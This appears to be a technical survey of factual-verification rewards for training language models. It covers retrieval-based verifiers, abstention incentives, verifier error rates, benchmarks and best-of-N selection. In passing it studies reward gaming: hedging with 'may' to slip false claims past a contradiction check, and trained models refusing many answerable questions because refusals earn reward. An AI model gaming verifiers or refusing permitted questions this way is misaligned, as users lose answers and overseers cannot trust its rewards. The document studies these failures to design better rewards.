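The paper defines an answer as correct if the evidence supports every claim in it. But the verifier prompt gives full marks to claims that are absent from the evidence, as long as nothing contradicts them. A reward of 1 therefore means that the verifier found no contradiction in eight passages, which is weaker evidence of truth than support for every claim would be.

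Retrieved passages usually cover more than a fixed reference answer, but they also vary with the answer being checked, so the verifier might compare B and E with different passages. Nobody has vetted the pages, which may be wrong or disagree with each other. The prompt for checking separate claims says to call a claim inconclusive when one source supports it and another contradicts it, but the whole-answer prompt has no such rule. The stored pages also depend on the recorded reply, so if an answer makes a false claim about something the reply never mentioned, the search may find nothing relevant and the claim will pass.

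Chen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. They tested long answers on biographies and on WildHallucination, which asks about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. They tested short answers on trivia questions from PopQA and graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and allowed the models to answer "I don't know". They also ran ten general benchmarks to see what else had changed, including AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of open-ended answers. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

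| Reward used in training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality rating from a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on the quality rating alone made long answers less accurate, as expected when the rating rewards detail more than accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised its rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

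Binary RAR and VeriScore both removed many unsupported claims from long answers, but Binary RAR did better by three points for the larger model and nine for the smaller one. On AlpacaEval, the larger model kept nearly all of its original score under Binary RAR and lost 12.5 points under VeriScore. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the VeriScore runs stopped after 1,000 steps to limit the damage to general quality, while the others typically ran for 2,000. In biographies, Binary RAR cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the removed claims were false.

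It is less clear that the yes-or-no format itself helps. When Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore to a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5, general quality still suffered. It also suffered when the Binary RAR verifier rated whole answers from 0 to 10. They conclude that checking the whole answer and giving a binary verdict are both necessary. Wang and colleagues, whose reward also has other terms, found little difference between a binary verdict and the fraction of supported claims. The fraction did slightly better on the accuracy of individual claims, but its advantage was smaller on the share of answers that were fully correct. A restricted comparison needs a set of accepted answers, and that is a stronger reason to use a binary verdict than these training results.

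### Omissions, hedges and "I don't know"

A contradiction rule does not treat omissions as errors, and Chen and colleagues' prompt makes this explicit. If the reward model does not favour fuller answers, the developer can require answers to include certain facts.

The contradiction test needs a separate rule for hedged claims. Read literally, "it may have been Scott" only expresses uncertainty and contradicts nothing, so a policy could get any false claim past the test by adding "may". The prompt that Chen and colleagues used to extract claims prevents this by removing the hedge and checking the underlying association. By contrast, "either Amundsen or Scott" is true but not very useful, so it should pass the test and then rank low.

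"I don't know" passes too, and how often a trained policy says it depends on the reward it earns. Let $R_c$ be the reward for a correct answer, $R_a$ for an abstention and $R_w$ for a wrong answer. A policy that has a probability $p$ of being right expects $pR_c + (1-p)R_w$ if it answers, so answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_w}.$$

Published methods differ widely in where they set this threshold. KnowRL, in the table, is another method that Fan and colleagues tested, and CorVer is their own.

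| Method | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% (never) |
| KnowRL, as Fan and colleagues ran it | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues, short answers | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| CorVer | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0% (always) |

The table covers only the part of each reward that depends on correctness. Under Binary RAR, that part never favours answering over abstaining, and only the KL penalty keeps the policy answering questions it would have answered before training. This worked fairly well. The trained Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 40%, up from 22%. When Chen and colleagues told it to give its best guess every time, it was right about as often as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

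KnowRL's incentive had a stronger effect on a smaller model. After 200 training steps, Qwen3-4B refused 66% of the questions in Fan and colleagues' tests, and its overall accuracy was lower than after 100 steps.

In a restricted comparison, an abstention belongs to the accepted set, so it ranks above every rejected answer. Its rank among the accepted answers depends on the reward model, which learned its scores from annotators who may rarely have seen a good abstention. The developer can avoid relying on those scores by giving abstentions a fixed score, chosen with the formula above. Whether a model abstains also depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" where appropriate. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model no longer refused any unanswerable questions.

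### Consistent, contradictory or missing

A checklist lets the developer reward completeness and accuracy separately. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* counts the checklist items that it has labelled consistent ($N_c$), contradictory ($N_x$) and missing ($N_m$), and computes

$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x+N_m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x},$$

and sets precision to 0 if every item is missing.

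A checklist might contain four facts: Amundsen's party was first, it arrived on 14 December 1911, the march took about eight weeks, and Scott's party arrived in January 1912. Answer A is consistent with two of these and omits the other two, so its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 1. Answer E is consistent with the same two but contradicts the third, so its recall is also 0.5 but its precision is 0.67. "I don't know" scores 0 on both, the same as an answer that gets all four facts wrong. The checklist scores therefore penalize abstention as heavily as CorVer does, whereas the contradiction rule gives it full marks.

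The checklist can't be used to assess claims it doesn't cover, so the researchers trained a second model to estimate the probability that each claim in the answer is true. They trained it on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. The final reward is a weighted sum of recall, precision and the average of these estimates, plus smaller terms for format, length and a preference reward model's score.

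They tried several weightings on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of facts in biographies that Wikipedia supported (FActScore) and how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on LongFact.

| Weights (recall, precision, truth estimate) | FActScore | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.8% | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 94.6% |
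| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 36.8% |

With the checklist alone, the model wrote fuller answers that were hardly more accurate. With the truth estimate alone, it became much more accurate, but the judge usually ranked its answers below the originals. The mixture kept most of both gains. But because the reward is a sum, covering more facts can still offset a contradiction. A restricted comparison could instead use the same labels to reject any answer that contradicts a checklist item, and leave omissions to the reward model.

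### Requiring support for every claim

Wang and colleagues took the stricter approach for long answers. Their reward is

$$f = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}},$$

where $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if the reference supports every claim and 0 otherwise. The format penalty is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information and 1 for one that answers the question and adds nothing.

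The two penalties together can't exceed 0.4, so every answer that passes the check scores at least 0.6 and every answer that fails scores at most 0. This orders answers as a restricted comparison does, except that it uses a grade for informativeness instead of the reward model's score and also ranks the rejected answers. A detailed false answer scores 0, and a brief false one scores −0.2.

On questions about supplied documents, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported claim rose from 47% to 79%. On LongFact, the share of answers with every claim correct rose from 38% to 73%. The number of claims per answer also fell, from 8.5 to 4.2 on the documents and from 22.6 to 14.7 on LongFact, so a density penalty of at most 0.2 was not enough to prevent this drop. On biographies, the share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%, but this measure counts refusals as correct, and human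 evaluators found that the trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of those prompts. Under the formula, a refusal apparently earns 0.8 even after the full density penalty because it contains no unsupported claim, which may explain the refusals.

### The cost of checking, and CorVer's alternative

Reinforcement learning repeats the check for every answer the policy samples. In an example from Fan and colleagues, 100 updates with three questions per update, 16 answers per question and five sentences per answer require 24,000 checks.

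Timings in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* give a rough estimate of how long each check takes. Scoring one long answer with FActScore took 198 seconds and about 52 searches when the steps ran one after another, or nearly 4 seconds per search and check. Running them in parallel took 10.6 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds each. At those rates, 24,000 checks would take about 25 hours in sequence or 80 minutes in parallel. The checklist and truth estimate together took 2 seconds per answer in parallel, because all the searching is done beforehand in a preparation stage, which took 20 hours.

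Fan and colleagues' method, CorVer, replaces the neural verifier with a count of words that occur together. A small language model (0.5 billion parameters) extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, and a program counts how often their main words occur near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence gets a reward of −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 if it is one to four, 0 if it is five to 19, and +0.1 if it is 20 or more. A lookup of this kind takes about 20 milliseconds in a far larger collection of text, so 24,000 lookups would take about eight minutes. The method adds these sentence rewards to a larger reward for the final answer, which a program compares with the reference answer and its aliases.

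To test whether the counts predict correctness, the researchers labelled 700 sentences from a model's answers. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and averaged their accuracy over five question-answering benchmarks. CorVer reached 35.5%, compared with 32.0% for FSPO and 30.5% for the untrained models. Training with CorVer took 1 hour 49 minutes on one graphics processor, while FSPO took 10 hours. CorVer had the highest accuracy in 17 of the 20 combinations of four models and five benchmarks. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 57.8% to 66.2% with the counts and to 59.6% without them. However, each result comes from a single training run, and some competing methods aim for something other than accuracy. KnowRL, for example, rewards abstention,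 which these benchmarks count as wrong.

The counts cannot detect a contradiction, because the method discards the relation between subject and object. "Scott was the first to reach the South Pole" would probably receive the full +0.1, since Scott and the South Pole appear together in many articles. Only the comparison with the reference answer would penalise C. In one published example, a sentence about the 1975 Stanley Cup final received +0.1 despite giving the wrong date for the deciding game, because the extractor had kept only the names of the teams. When Fan and colleagues added the relation to the search, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by nearly five points.

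Rare facts have the opposite problem, since 24% of the zero-count sentences were correct. CorVer tolerates such errors because the reward for a correct final answer outweighs them. In a restricted comparison, nothing offsets them, because a single wrong rejection removes the answer. It would therefore be safer to send low-count sentences to a neural verifier than to reject answers because of them.

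## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

Once the references and the acceptance rule are in place, the developer should measure how often the verifier is wrong. Like the audit of the reward model, this test uses labelled answers from the policy. The developer compares the labels with the verifier's verdicts. Labellers shouldn't see the verdicts, which might sway them.

For each answer, labellers should decide separately whether it contradicts the reference and whether it is factually correct. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, labelled sentences in two similar stages. One annotator marked whether a sentence agreed with the supporting documents. A second, who could also search the web and consult other sources, then decided whether it was true and wrote a short reason. Having both labels helps to show why the verifier passed a false answer. In the South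 Pole example, E passes because of a gap in the one-line reference, but if C passed, the verifier would need fixing.

### Two error rates

The developer should report two error rates separately: the false-acceptance rate $a$, which is the fraction of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and the false-rejection rate $b$, which is the fraction of correct answers it rejects. A false acceptance lets the reward model rank a wrong answer first, but a false rejection does little harm if the policy produced several other correct answers.

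Suppose $a$ is 10%, $b$ is 5%, and the policy writes 1,000 answers to an ordinary prompt and 1,000 to a hard one. It gets 60% right on the ordinary prompt and 10% right on the hard one.

| | Ordinary prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 100 |
| Correct answers accepted | 570 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 90 |
| Share of the accepted set that is wrong | 6.6% | 48.6% |

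In general, if a share $q$ of the answers is correct, the wrong share of the accepted set is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,a}{(1-q)\,a + q\,(1-b)}.$$

The verifier is equally good in both columns. It divides the odds that an answer is wrong by $(1-b)/a$, which is 9.5 here. On the hard prompt the odds start at nine to one, so they end up close to even.

A developer who looks only at a single average can miss this problem. If the two prompts above made up the whole test, 130 of the 795 accepted answers would be wrong, or 16%. But the system has to give one answer to each prompt, and a random choice from each accepted set would be wrong 28% of the time. The pooled figure is lower because the hard prompt contributes few of the accepted answers. Choosing by reward-model score instead of at random can raise the error rate further. The developer should therefore group the test prompts by how often the policy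 gets them right and measure both error rates in each group, because the verifier may also make more mistakes on hard prompts.

### How many wrong answers to label

For at least 95% of the accepted answers on the hard prompt to be correct, the false-acceptance rate would have to be below about 0.6%. Showing that a rate is that low takes a lot of labelling.

If the labellers find 300 wrong answers and the verifier rejects them all, the interval formula for inversion rates gives a margin of error of zero, even though the verifier might still accept other wrong answers. It is better to calculate the highest false-acceptance rate $a$ that is still plausible given this result. The chance of no false acceptances among $n$ wrong answers is $(1-a)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $a$ of roughly $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 answers. If the verifier did accept 1% of wrong answers, about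 9% of the accepted set on the hard prompt would be wrong. Lowering the limit to 0.6% would take more than 500 wrong answers with no false acceptances. The wrong answers should come from different prompts, as in the audit of the reward model.

Labelling mistakes matter more here than they did for the inversion rate. Suppose the true false-acceptance rate is 1%, 60% of answers are correct, and labellers mislabel 2% of all answers. The verifier will accept most of the correct answers mislabelled as wrong. These will outnumber the real false acceptances and raise the measured rate to nearly 4%. A second labeller should recheck every answer on which the first label and the verdict disagree. They should also recheck a random sample of the rest, because a wrong answer that both the first labeller and the verifier accepted will look like a correct acceptance.

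### Why plain accuracy misleads

Ma and colleagues built a dataset of 93,322 sentences from answers to search queries, and 86.86% of the sentences are correct. A verifier that accepted every sentence would be 86.86% accurate, but its false-acceptance rate would be 100%.

They used the data to train reward models that label each sentence as correct or incorrect. The published scores imply that the best of these labelled about 86.3% of the test sentences correctly, while accepting every sentence would have scored 87.9%. The model caught about 30% of the incorrect sentences and wrongly flagged about 6% of the correct ones. These separate rates show that it is a weak verifier but does detect some errors, whereas accuracy alone makes it look worse than no check at all.

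For this reason, Ma and colleagues compared models mainly by their F1 score on incorrect sentences. F1 is high only if a model catches most of the errors and most of the sentences it flags are errors. The scores ranged from 0.26, for a model trained on whole-answer scores, to 0.34, for the best model.

The imbalance also affected training. When reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for labelling sentences correctly, the model did worse than it had after supervised training alone. Adding a reward for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one reversed this.

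### VerifyBench

Public benchmarks can help a developer shortlist verifiers before labelling anything. VerifyBench, which Yan and colleagues built, gives the model a question, a reference answer and a single response. The model has to decide whether that response is correct, rather than rank several responses. A factual verifier has to make the same kind of decision.

The questions come from 41 sources and cover mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Yan and colleagues collected responses from 22 language models. At least two people labelled each response, and another settled any disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

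VerifyBench has a harder version, VerifyBench-Hard. Five strong models judged about 1.45 million responses, and people then labelled a sample of those on which the models split three to two. Of the 1,000 responses in the final set, 709 are wrong.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| math-verify (matching rules) | 66.95% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.05% | 43.2% |
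| GPT-4o | 93.15% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained as a verifier) | 92.55% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85% | 87.9% |

On the hard set, GPT-4o is barely more accurate than a rule that rejects everything. The matching rules did far worse than GPT-4o on the main set but are more accurate than it here, probably because they reject most responses and most responses in this set are wrong. Yan and colleagues report that larger models are more likely to accept wrong answers, and they attribute the set's high share of wrong responses to this. Qwen3-32B was one of the five models whose disagreements defined the hard set, so its low score partly reflects how they chose the cases.

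Picking out cases where several models disagree is also a good way to find a verifier's mistakes in the developer's own data. But these cases can't be used to estimate the verifier's usual error rates, because they leave out the easy cases.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) show the two kinds of error more clearly in a separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*. They collected about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics and science, and compared models trained as verifiers with general-purpose ones. The trained verifiers were more accurate but rejected more correct answers, while the general-purpose models accepted more incorrect ones. The main results are in two unlabelled columns, which appear to be accuracy and recall (the share of correct answers accepted). If so, the trained verifier xVerify-9B-C was 91% accurate and rejected 15% of correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct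 was 84% accurate and rejected 6%.

These figures imply that xVerify accepts about 4% of wrong answers and Qwen about 25%, a much larger difference than the seven-point gap in their accuracy. On a prompt where only 10% of answers are correct, about 30% of the answers xVerify accepted would be wrong, compared with about 70% for Qwen.

Both benchmarks mostly test whether a final answer matches a reference. Yan and colleagues left out open-ended questions and kept those whose answers are numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options or short pieces of text. Even on these, gpt-oss-120b scored 99.2% on multiple choice but 91.4% on short text, and paragraphs of prose are harder to verify.

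Benchmarks that test claims against written evidence are closer to that job, but they may be too easy. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed about 24,000 reasoning traces, all written by GPT-4o-mini, for claims from nine datasets. Most claims could be checked by finding a statement in the evidence and comparing it with the claim. Few required combining several sentences or working with numbers. A verifier that scores well on such datasets could still miss the thirty-day march in E if the reference gave only the departure and arrival dates, because it would have to calculate the length of the march. The types of failure also varied widely between general, scientific and mathematical claims, which is another reason to label the policy's own answers.

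### Judging long answers

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tests how well automatic methods judge paragraph-length answers when given a reference. The benchmark has 7,323 pairs of answers to 1,618 questions, which come from Chinese examinations and a Reddit forum for simple explanations. For each pair, the judge must use the reference to decide which answer is better, mainly in accuracy and completeness, or declare a tie. The researchers chose answers of similar quality to make this difficult.

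Three people with doctorates agreed with the benchmark's labels 79.9% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5, 57.5% for GPT-4o and 47.7% for judging by length alone. Of the models tested, GPT-4o was best at recognising ties, but it identified only 9.2% of them in English and 14.6% in Chinese. Fan, Ling and colleagues examined the errors of two models and found that most came from failing to pick out the key points or from not penalising irrelevant or incorrect information.

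These scores measure how well a model compares two answers, so they are not false-acceptance rates. A verifier can correctly accept both answers in a pair without knowing which is better. Still, GPT-4o scored 93% on VerifyBench, so a good result on short answers does not guarantee that a model can use a reference to judge long ones. Human specialists disagreed with the labels on one pair in five, so a developer should also expect some disagreement about long single answers, and should measure it before treating the labels as correct.

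### A strict threshold

Making a verifier stricter involves the same trade-off as raising a reward-model threshold. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains models to diagnose heart conditions from intensive-care records. A program turns each predicted and reference diagnosis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program accepts a prediction if the prediction's similarity to at least one reference diagnosis is above 0.80.

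Tamo and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with those of a language-model judge on 24,896 pairs of diagnoses from trained models. The judge agreed with 98.0% of the program's acceptances (its precision). It rejected the other 145, which they describe as near misses, such as "left bundle branch block" for "atrioventricular and left bundle-branch block". Recall was only 58.0%, because the program often failed to match diagnoses that were worded differently. The comparison used no human labels, so it can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the program share.

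Together, the figures imply that about half of the predictions were correct, with a false-acceptance rate of about 1.1% and a false-rejection rate of 42%. Precision depends on the share of predictions that are correct. If only 10% had been correct, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 85%.

This dependence complicates one of the paper's conclusions. Precision for untrained models was 97.2%, close to the figure for trained models, and Tamo and colleagues treat this as evidence that training had not taught the models to exploit the program. But training also made the models' diagnoses more accurate, which tends to raise precision even if the program's error rates stay the same. Comparing false-acceptance rates before and after training would be better evidence.

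Tamo and colleagues chose the strict threshold because they would rather miss some correct diagnoses than reward wrong ones. Their reward also has other terms, so a rejected diagnosis can still receive some reward. The same threshold would do more harm in a restricted comparison. If only one of the policy's answers to a prompt is correct, a verifier with a 42% false-rejection rate will discard it 42% of the time, and any answers it accepts in those cases will be wrong.

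### Errors in the reference

A verifier can apply its rule correctly and still reject a true answer if the reference is wrong. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, which rewards consistency with retrieved evidence without checking whether the evidence is correct or up to date.

Some references were correct when written but are now out of date. A reference from 2022 would list NATO as having thirty members. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so the verifier would now reject the right number and accept the old one. Adding a date to each reference, and an expiry date where the fact is likely to change, makes these cases easier to find.

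Other questions have more than one valid answer. Some sources date Amundsen's arrival at the South Pole to 15 December rather than 14 December, and both dates are defensible because the eastern and western hemispheres meet at the Pole. A verifier with "14 December" as its reference would reject "15 December". Valid answers can also differ in the names and units they use. Li and colleagues' labelling rules treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, and accept both common and technical names for chemicals.

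When the reference for a disputed question picks one side, the verifier may reject honest answers. Frederick Cook and Robert Peary both claimed to have reached the North Pole first, and historians doubt both claims. If the reference is "Robert Peary, in 1909", the verifier may reject an answer that explains the doubts. The reference should describe the dispute instead, or the developer should leave the question out.

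A true reference can also mislead a verifier. Ma and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the novel *1984* was published in 1949. An answer that it was written in 1949 seems to agree, but by their account Orwell wrote it in 1948. A verifier that treats "written" and "published" as equivalent will accept the mistake.

Repeated rejections can reveal many of these problems. A verifier that rejects 5% of correct answers at random would reject four or more of eight correct answers to the same prompt only about once in 2,700 prompts. If that happens often, the cause is probably a problem with the reference or the verifier's consistent misreading of it. The following procedure uses this fact.

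1. For each rejection, the verifier records the claim it objected to and the part of the reference that the claim contradicts.
2. The developer groups the rejections by prompt and by part of the reference, and picks out prompts where at least half of the answers failed for the same reason. If a different language model makes the same claim, the prompt moves up the list.
3. Two labellers check the disputed claim in current sources without seeing the reference. Many of these claims will turn out to be common mistakes by the policy, in which case the reference stays as it is.
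4. If the claim is true, the developer corrects the reference, adds the alternative answer or describes the dispute. If the labellers can't agree, the developer drops the prompt. Fan, Ling and colleagues were similarly cautious, and discarded a reference if either of two annotators judged it invalid.
5. The verifier rechecks the stored answers against the new references, and the developer recalculates both error rates.

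The procedure can't find a wrong reference that agrees with the policy's own mistake. If the policy learned from old text that NATO has thirty members, and the reference also gives thirty, the verifier will accept the answer every time, so there will be no rejections to investigate. To find these cases, labellers have to check a random sample of accepted answers against independent sources.

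## Selecting answers and building preference pairs

A developer can use a factual verifier without online training, either to choose among several answers or to prepare preference data for a later training run. The simpler use is choosing, which can be done with filtered best-of-N. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the system discards those that fail the check and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward-model score. In the South Pole example, the system returns answer B when it uses the fuller reference.

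The verifier can check the N answers in descending order of reward-model score and stop at the first one that passes, because that is the highest-scoring accepted answer. In the example, it checks C, E and B, then stops without checking A or D. On the ordinary prompt in the previous section, 61% of answers passed. If passing is unrelated to score, finding an accepted answer there takes fewer than two checks on average, however large N is. If the reward model tends to score false answers higher, the search takes longer but still returns the highest-scoring accepted answer.

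### When no answer passes

Sometimes the verifier rejects every answer in a batch. On the hard prompt in the previous section, 18.5% of answers passed, so a batch of four would contain no accepted answer 44% of the time, and a batch of 16 about 4% of the time. When this happens, the system shouldn't fall back on the highest-scoring answer, because that answer failed the check.

The developer should count an empty batch as a failure in an evaluation and report how often it happens. When generating data, the developer can instead sample more answers and drop the prompt if none passes. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), which trains models to judge claims against a document and quote the evidence, saves money by sampling heavily only for examples that still lack a correct verdict. One answer from each of two models gave a correct verdict on 86.2% of the training examples. Up to 40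 further samples for each remaining example raised this to 96.5%, and the method dropped the remaining 253 examples.

Both of these uses start from a prepared set of prompts, so the developer can write references in advance. A live system rarely has a reference, though a help desk with vetted answers to common questions is an exception. If a system did have one, it could give it to the user or have the policy write an answer from it. A live system without references can retrieve documents and check answers against those, as Chen and colleagues did in training, but nobody will have vetted the documents. For most questions, then, users benefit from the references only through a model that the developer has already trained with them.

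### How selection magnifies false acceptances

On the ordinary prompt, 4% of all answers were wrong but accepted. Suppose the reward model scores every such answer above every correct one. Filtered best-of-N then returns a wrong answer whenever the batch contains at least one false acceptance. If these make up a share $f$ of independent samples, the probability is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

| N | Chance of returning a wrong answer when $f$ = 4% |
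|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 16 | 48% |
| 64 | 93% |

This is a worst case, because it assumes that the reward model always prefers a wrong answer that was accepted. If the scores were unrelated to truth, the returned answer would be wrong about 6.6% of the time, the same as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and a larger N would not change that.

The calculation also assumes that every prompt has the same $f$, but false acceptances tend to cluster on particular prompts, such as those where the reference has a gap. If $f$ were 40% on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, the average would still be 4%, but best-of-16 would go wrong on only about 10% of prompts. Any such variation lowers the overall figure, because the formula rises more slowly as $f$ grows.

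To estimate the real rate, the developer can have the policy write 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, rank the accepted ones by reward-model score, and have people label the top ten for each prompt. The answer at rank $i$ is the one that best-of-16 would return, from a random 16 of the 64, with probability

$$\binom{64-i}{15}\bigg/\binom{64}{16}.$$

When 16 answers are drawn at random from 64, the top-ranked answer has a 25% chance of being selected and the next has a 19% chance. The error rate for that prompt is the sum of these probabilities over the wrong answers. The first ten ranks account for 96% of the total, so labelling more would change little. The same labels work for any N between 16 and 64. If the error rate rises over that range, the reward model is scoring false acceptances too highly, and a smaller N would be safer.

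*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the best N can be very small for programming tasks, where a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug. It calculated that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best N is five or fewer for all four models, even if generating attempts took no compute. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where wrong programs pass the tests more often. At that ratio of harm to benefit, an answer is worth returning only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Accepted answers to the hard prompt have about a 51% chance, so "I don't know" would be the better reply.

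Rao, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026). They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing solution, then had human experts recheck a sample of the passing ones. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Some of the wrong solutions were lucky guesses that reached the correct final answer through broken reasoning, so the percentages may not carry over to factual questions, but the upward trend probably does. Two language-model judges found only about a quarter to a half as many errors as the experts, which is a good reason to have people do the labelling.

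Calling the verifier twice helps only if the two calls make different mistakes. If each call independently accepts 10% of wrong answers, requiring both to accept cuts the rate to 1%, though it also rejects more correct answers. If both calls accept the same wrong answers, the rate stays at 10%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore includes the correlation between repeated calls when calculating how many samples and checks to run.

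### When checking is expensive

If a check costs much more than an answer, the developer also has to decide how many answers to collect before checking any. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* treats this as a search for one accepted answer at the lowest cost. Let $c_{\text{rew}}$ be the cost of generating and scoring an answer, $c_{\text{ver}}$ the cost of a check, and $h(r)$ the probability that an answer with score $r$ will pass. If the developer knew $h$, the cheapest policy would be to check an answer whenever $h(r)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and discard it otherwise. The threshold solves

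$$c_{\text{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(h(R)-\tau,\,0)] = \tau\, c_{\text{rew}},$$

and the expected total cost is $c_{\text{ver}}/\tau$.

Suppose generating an answer takes 1 unit of work and checking it takes 10. A fifth of answers get a high score and pass 60% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. The threshold for checking an answer is then a 40% chance of passing, so the system checks only the high-scoring answers and uses an average of 25 units per passing answer. Checking every answer would take about 69.

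In practice the developer doesn't know $h$, so the paper proposes an algorithm, ADAP, that works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it generates new answers, adds them to the pool of unchecked ones, and checks the pool from the highest score down until an answer passes or the round's checks run out. As long as a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the policy with the lowest expected cost. This bound is too loose for budgeting, but it guarantees that ADAP's expected cost stays fairly low on prompts where the lowest possible expected cost is low.

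The researchers tested ADAP on competition mathematics and programming, with a check costing ten times as much as an answer. They kept only problems that the policy had solved at least once, which left 27 of 60 in mathematics and 83 in programming. ADAP solved all of these. At the same average cost, the best strategy with a fixed number of samples and checks succeeded in 74.4% of the mathematics trials and 88% of the programming trials. ADAP still used about three times as much in mathematics, and four times as much in programming, as a budget chosen for each trial with hindsight.

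The inversion test described earlier shows whether the assumption about scores is reasonable for factual questions. If fluent false answers get the highest scores, ADAP will check them first. It also needs a limit on the number of checks, because it would never stop on a prompt that the policy can't answer. ADAP should save the most when each check involves many searches or a human expert. A check that uses a single call to a language model may take little more compute than generating the answer.

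### Which pairs to keep

Developers can use preference pairs to train the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or to train a new reward model. With the fuller reference, the five South Pole answers give these ten pairs.

| Pair | Number | Source of the label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of A, B, D with one of C, E | 6 | Verifier | Keep those that B wins |
| Two of A, B, D | 3 | Reward model | Keep if the score gap is large |
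| C with E | 1 | None | Drop |

The verifier labels all six of its pairs correctly, but training on D over E would teach the policy to favour vague answers. Using only the best accepted answer as the winner excludes that pair and leaves B over C and B over E. Both are valuable because the reward model alone would have ranked C and E above B.

Among the accepted answers, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 80% of annotators would prefer B to D, 69% would prefer B to A, and 65% would prefer A to D. Requiring a reward gap of at least 1 would keep only the preference for B over D.

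The one-line reference does not rule out answer E, so three of the ten pairs would train the policy to prefer a false answer. A developer who finds a gap like this after building the dataset has to correct the reference and rebuild the affected pairs.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, used nearly the same rule to train judges, which are models that read two answers, write out their reasons and pick the better one. They sampled eight judgments of each pair of answers and scored each judgment

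$$Q = \frac{O + \lambda q}{1+\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $O$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ rates the quality of the reasons from 0 to 1. Because $\lambda$ is below 1, a correct verdict with the worst reasons still scores higher than a wrong verdict with the best. A developer could build a restricted comparison into a single score in the same way, by first rescaling the reward model's scores to lie between 0 and 1.

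When some of the eight verdicts were correct and some wrong, they paired the highest-scoring judgment with the lowest. When all eight were correct, they paired the best reasons with the worst if the gap was large enough. They discarded the set when all eight were wrong. About 3,000 of their 8,000 pairs came from sets with only correct verdicts.

Sun, Bai and colleagues compared this with training on the same source data using only the correctness of the verdicts. Their method raised a Qwen3-8B judge's score from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well models compare answers. A Llama model improved by similar amounts. Ranking the correct judgments therefore seems to add useful information, although the researchers rated the reasons with a purpose-built procedure, which may be more reliable than an ordinary reward model.

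A coarse second score produces fewer such pairs. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, the candidates that passed the filter tied on 70.6% of examples, usually because all their quotations matched the document exactly. Reward models rarely produce exact ties, but requiring a minimum score gap similarly removes pairs whose scores are too close.

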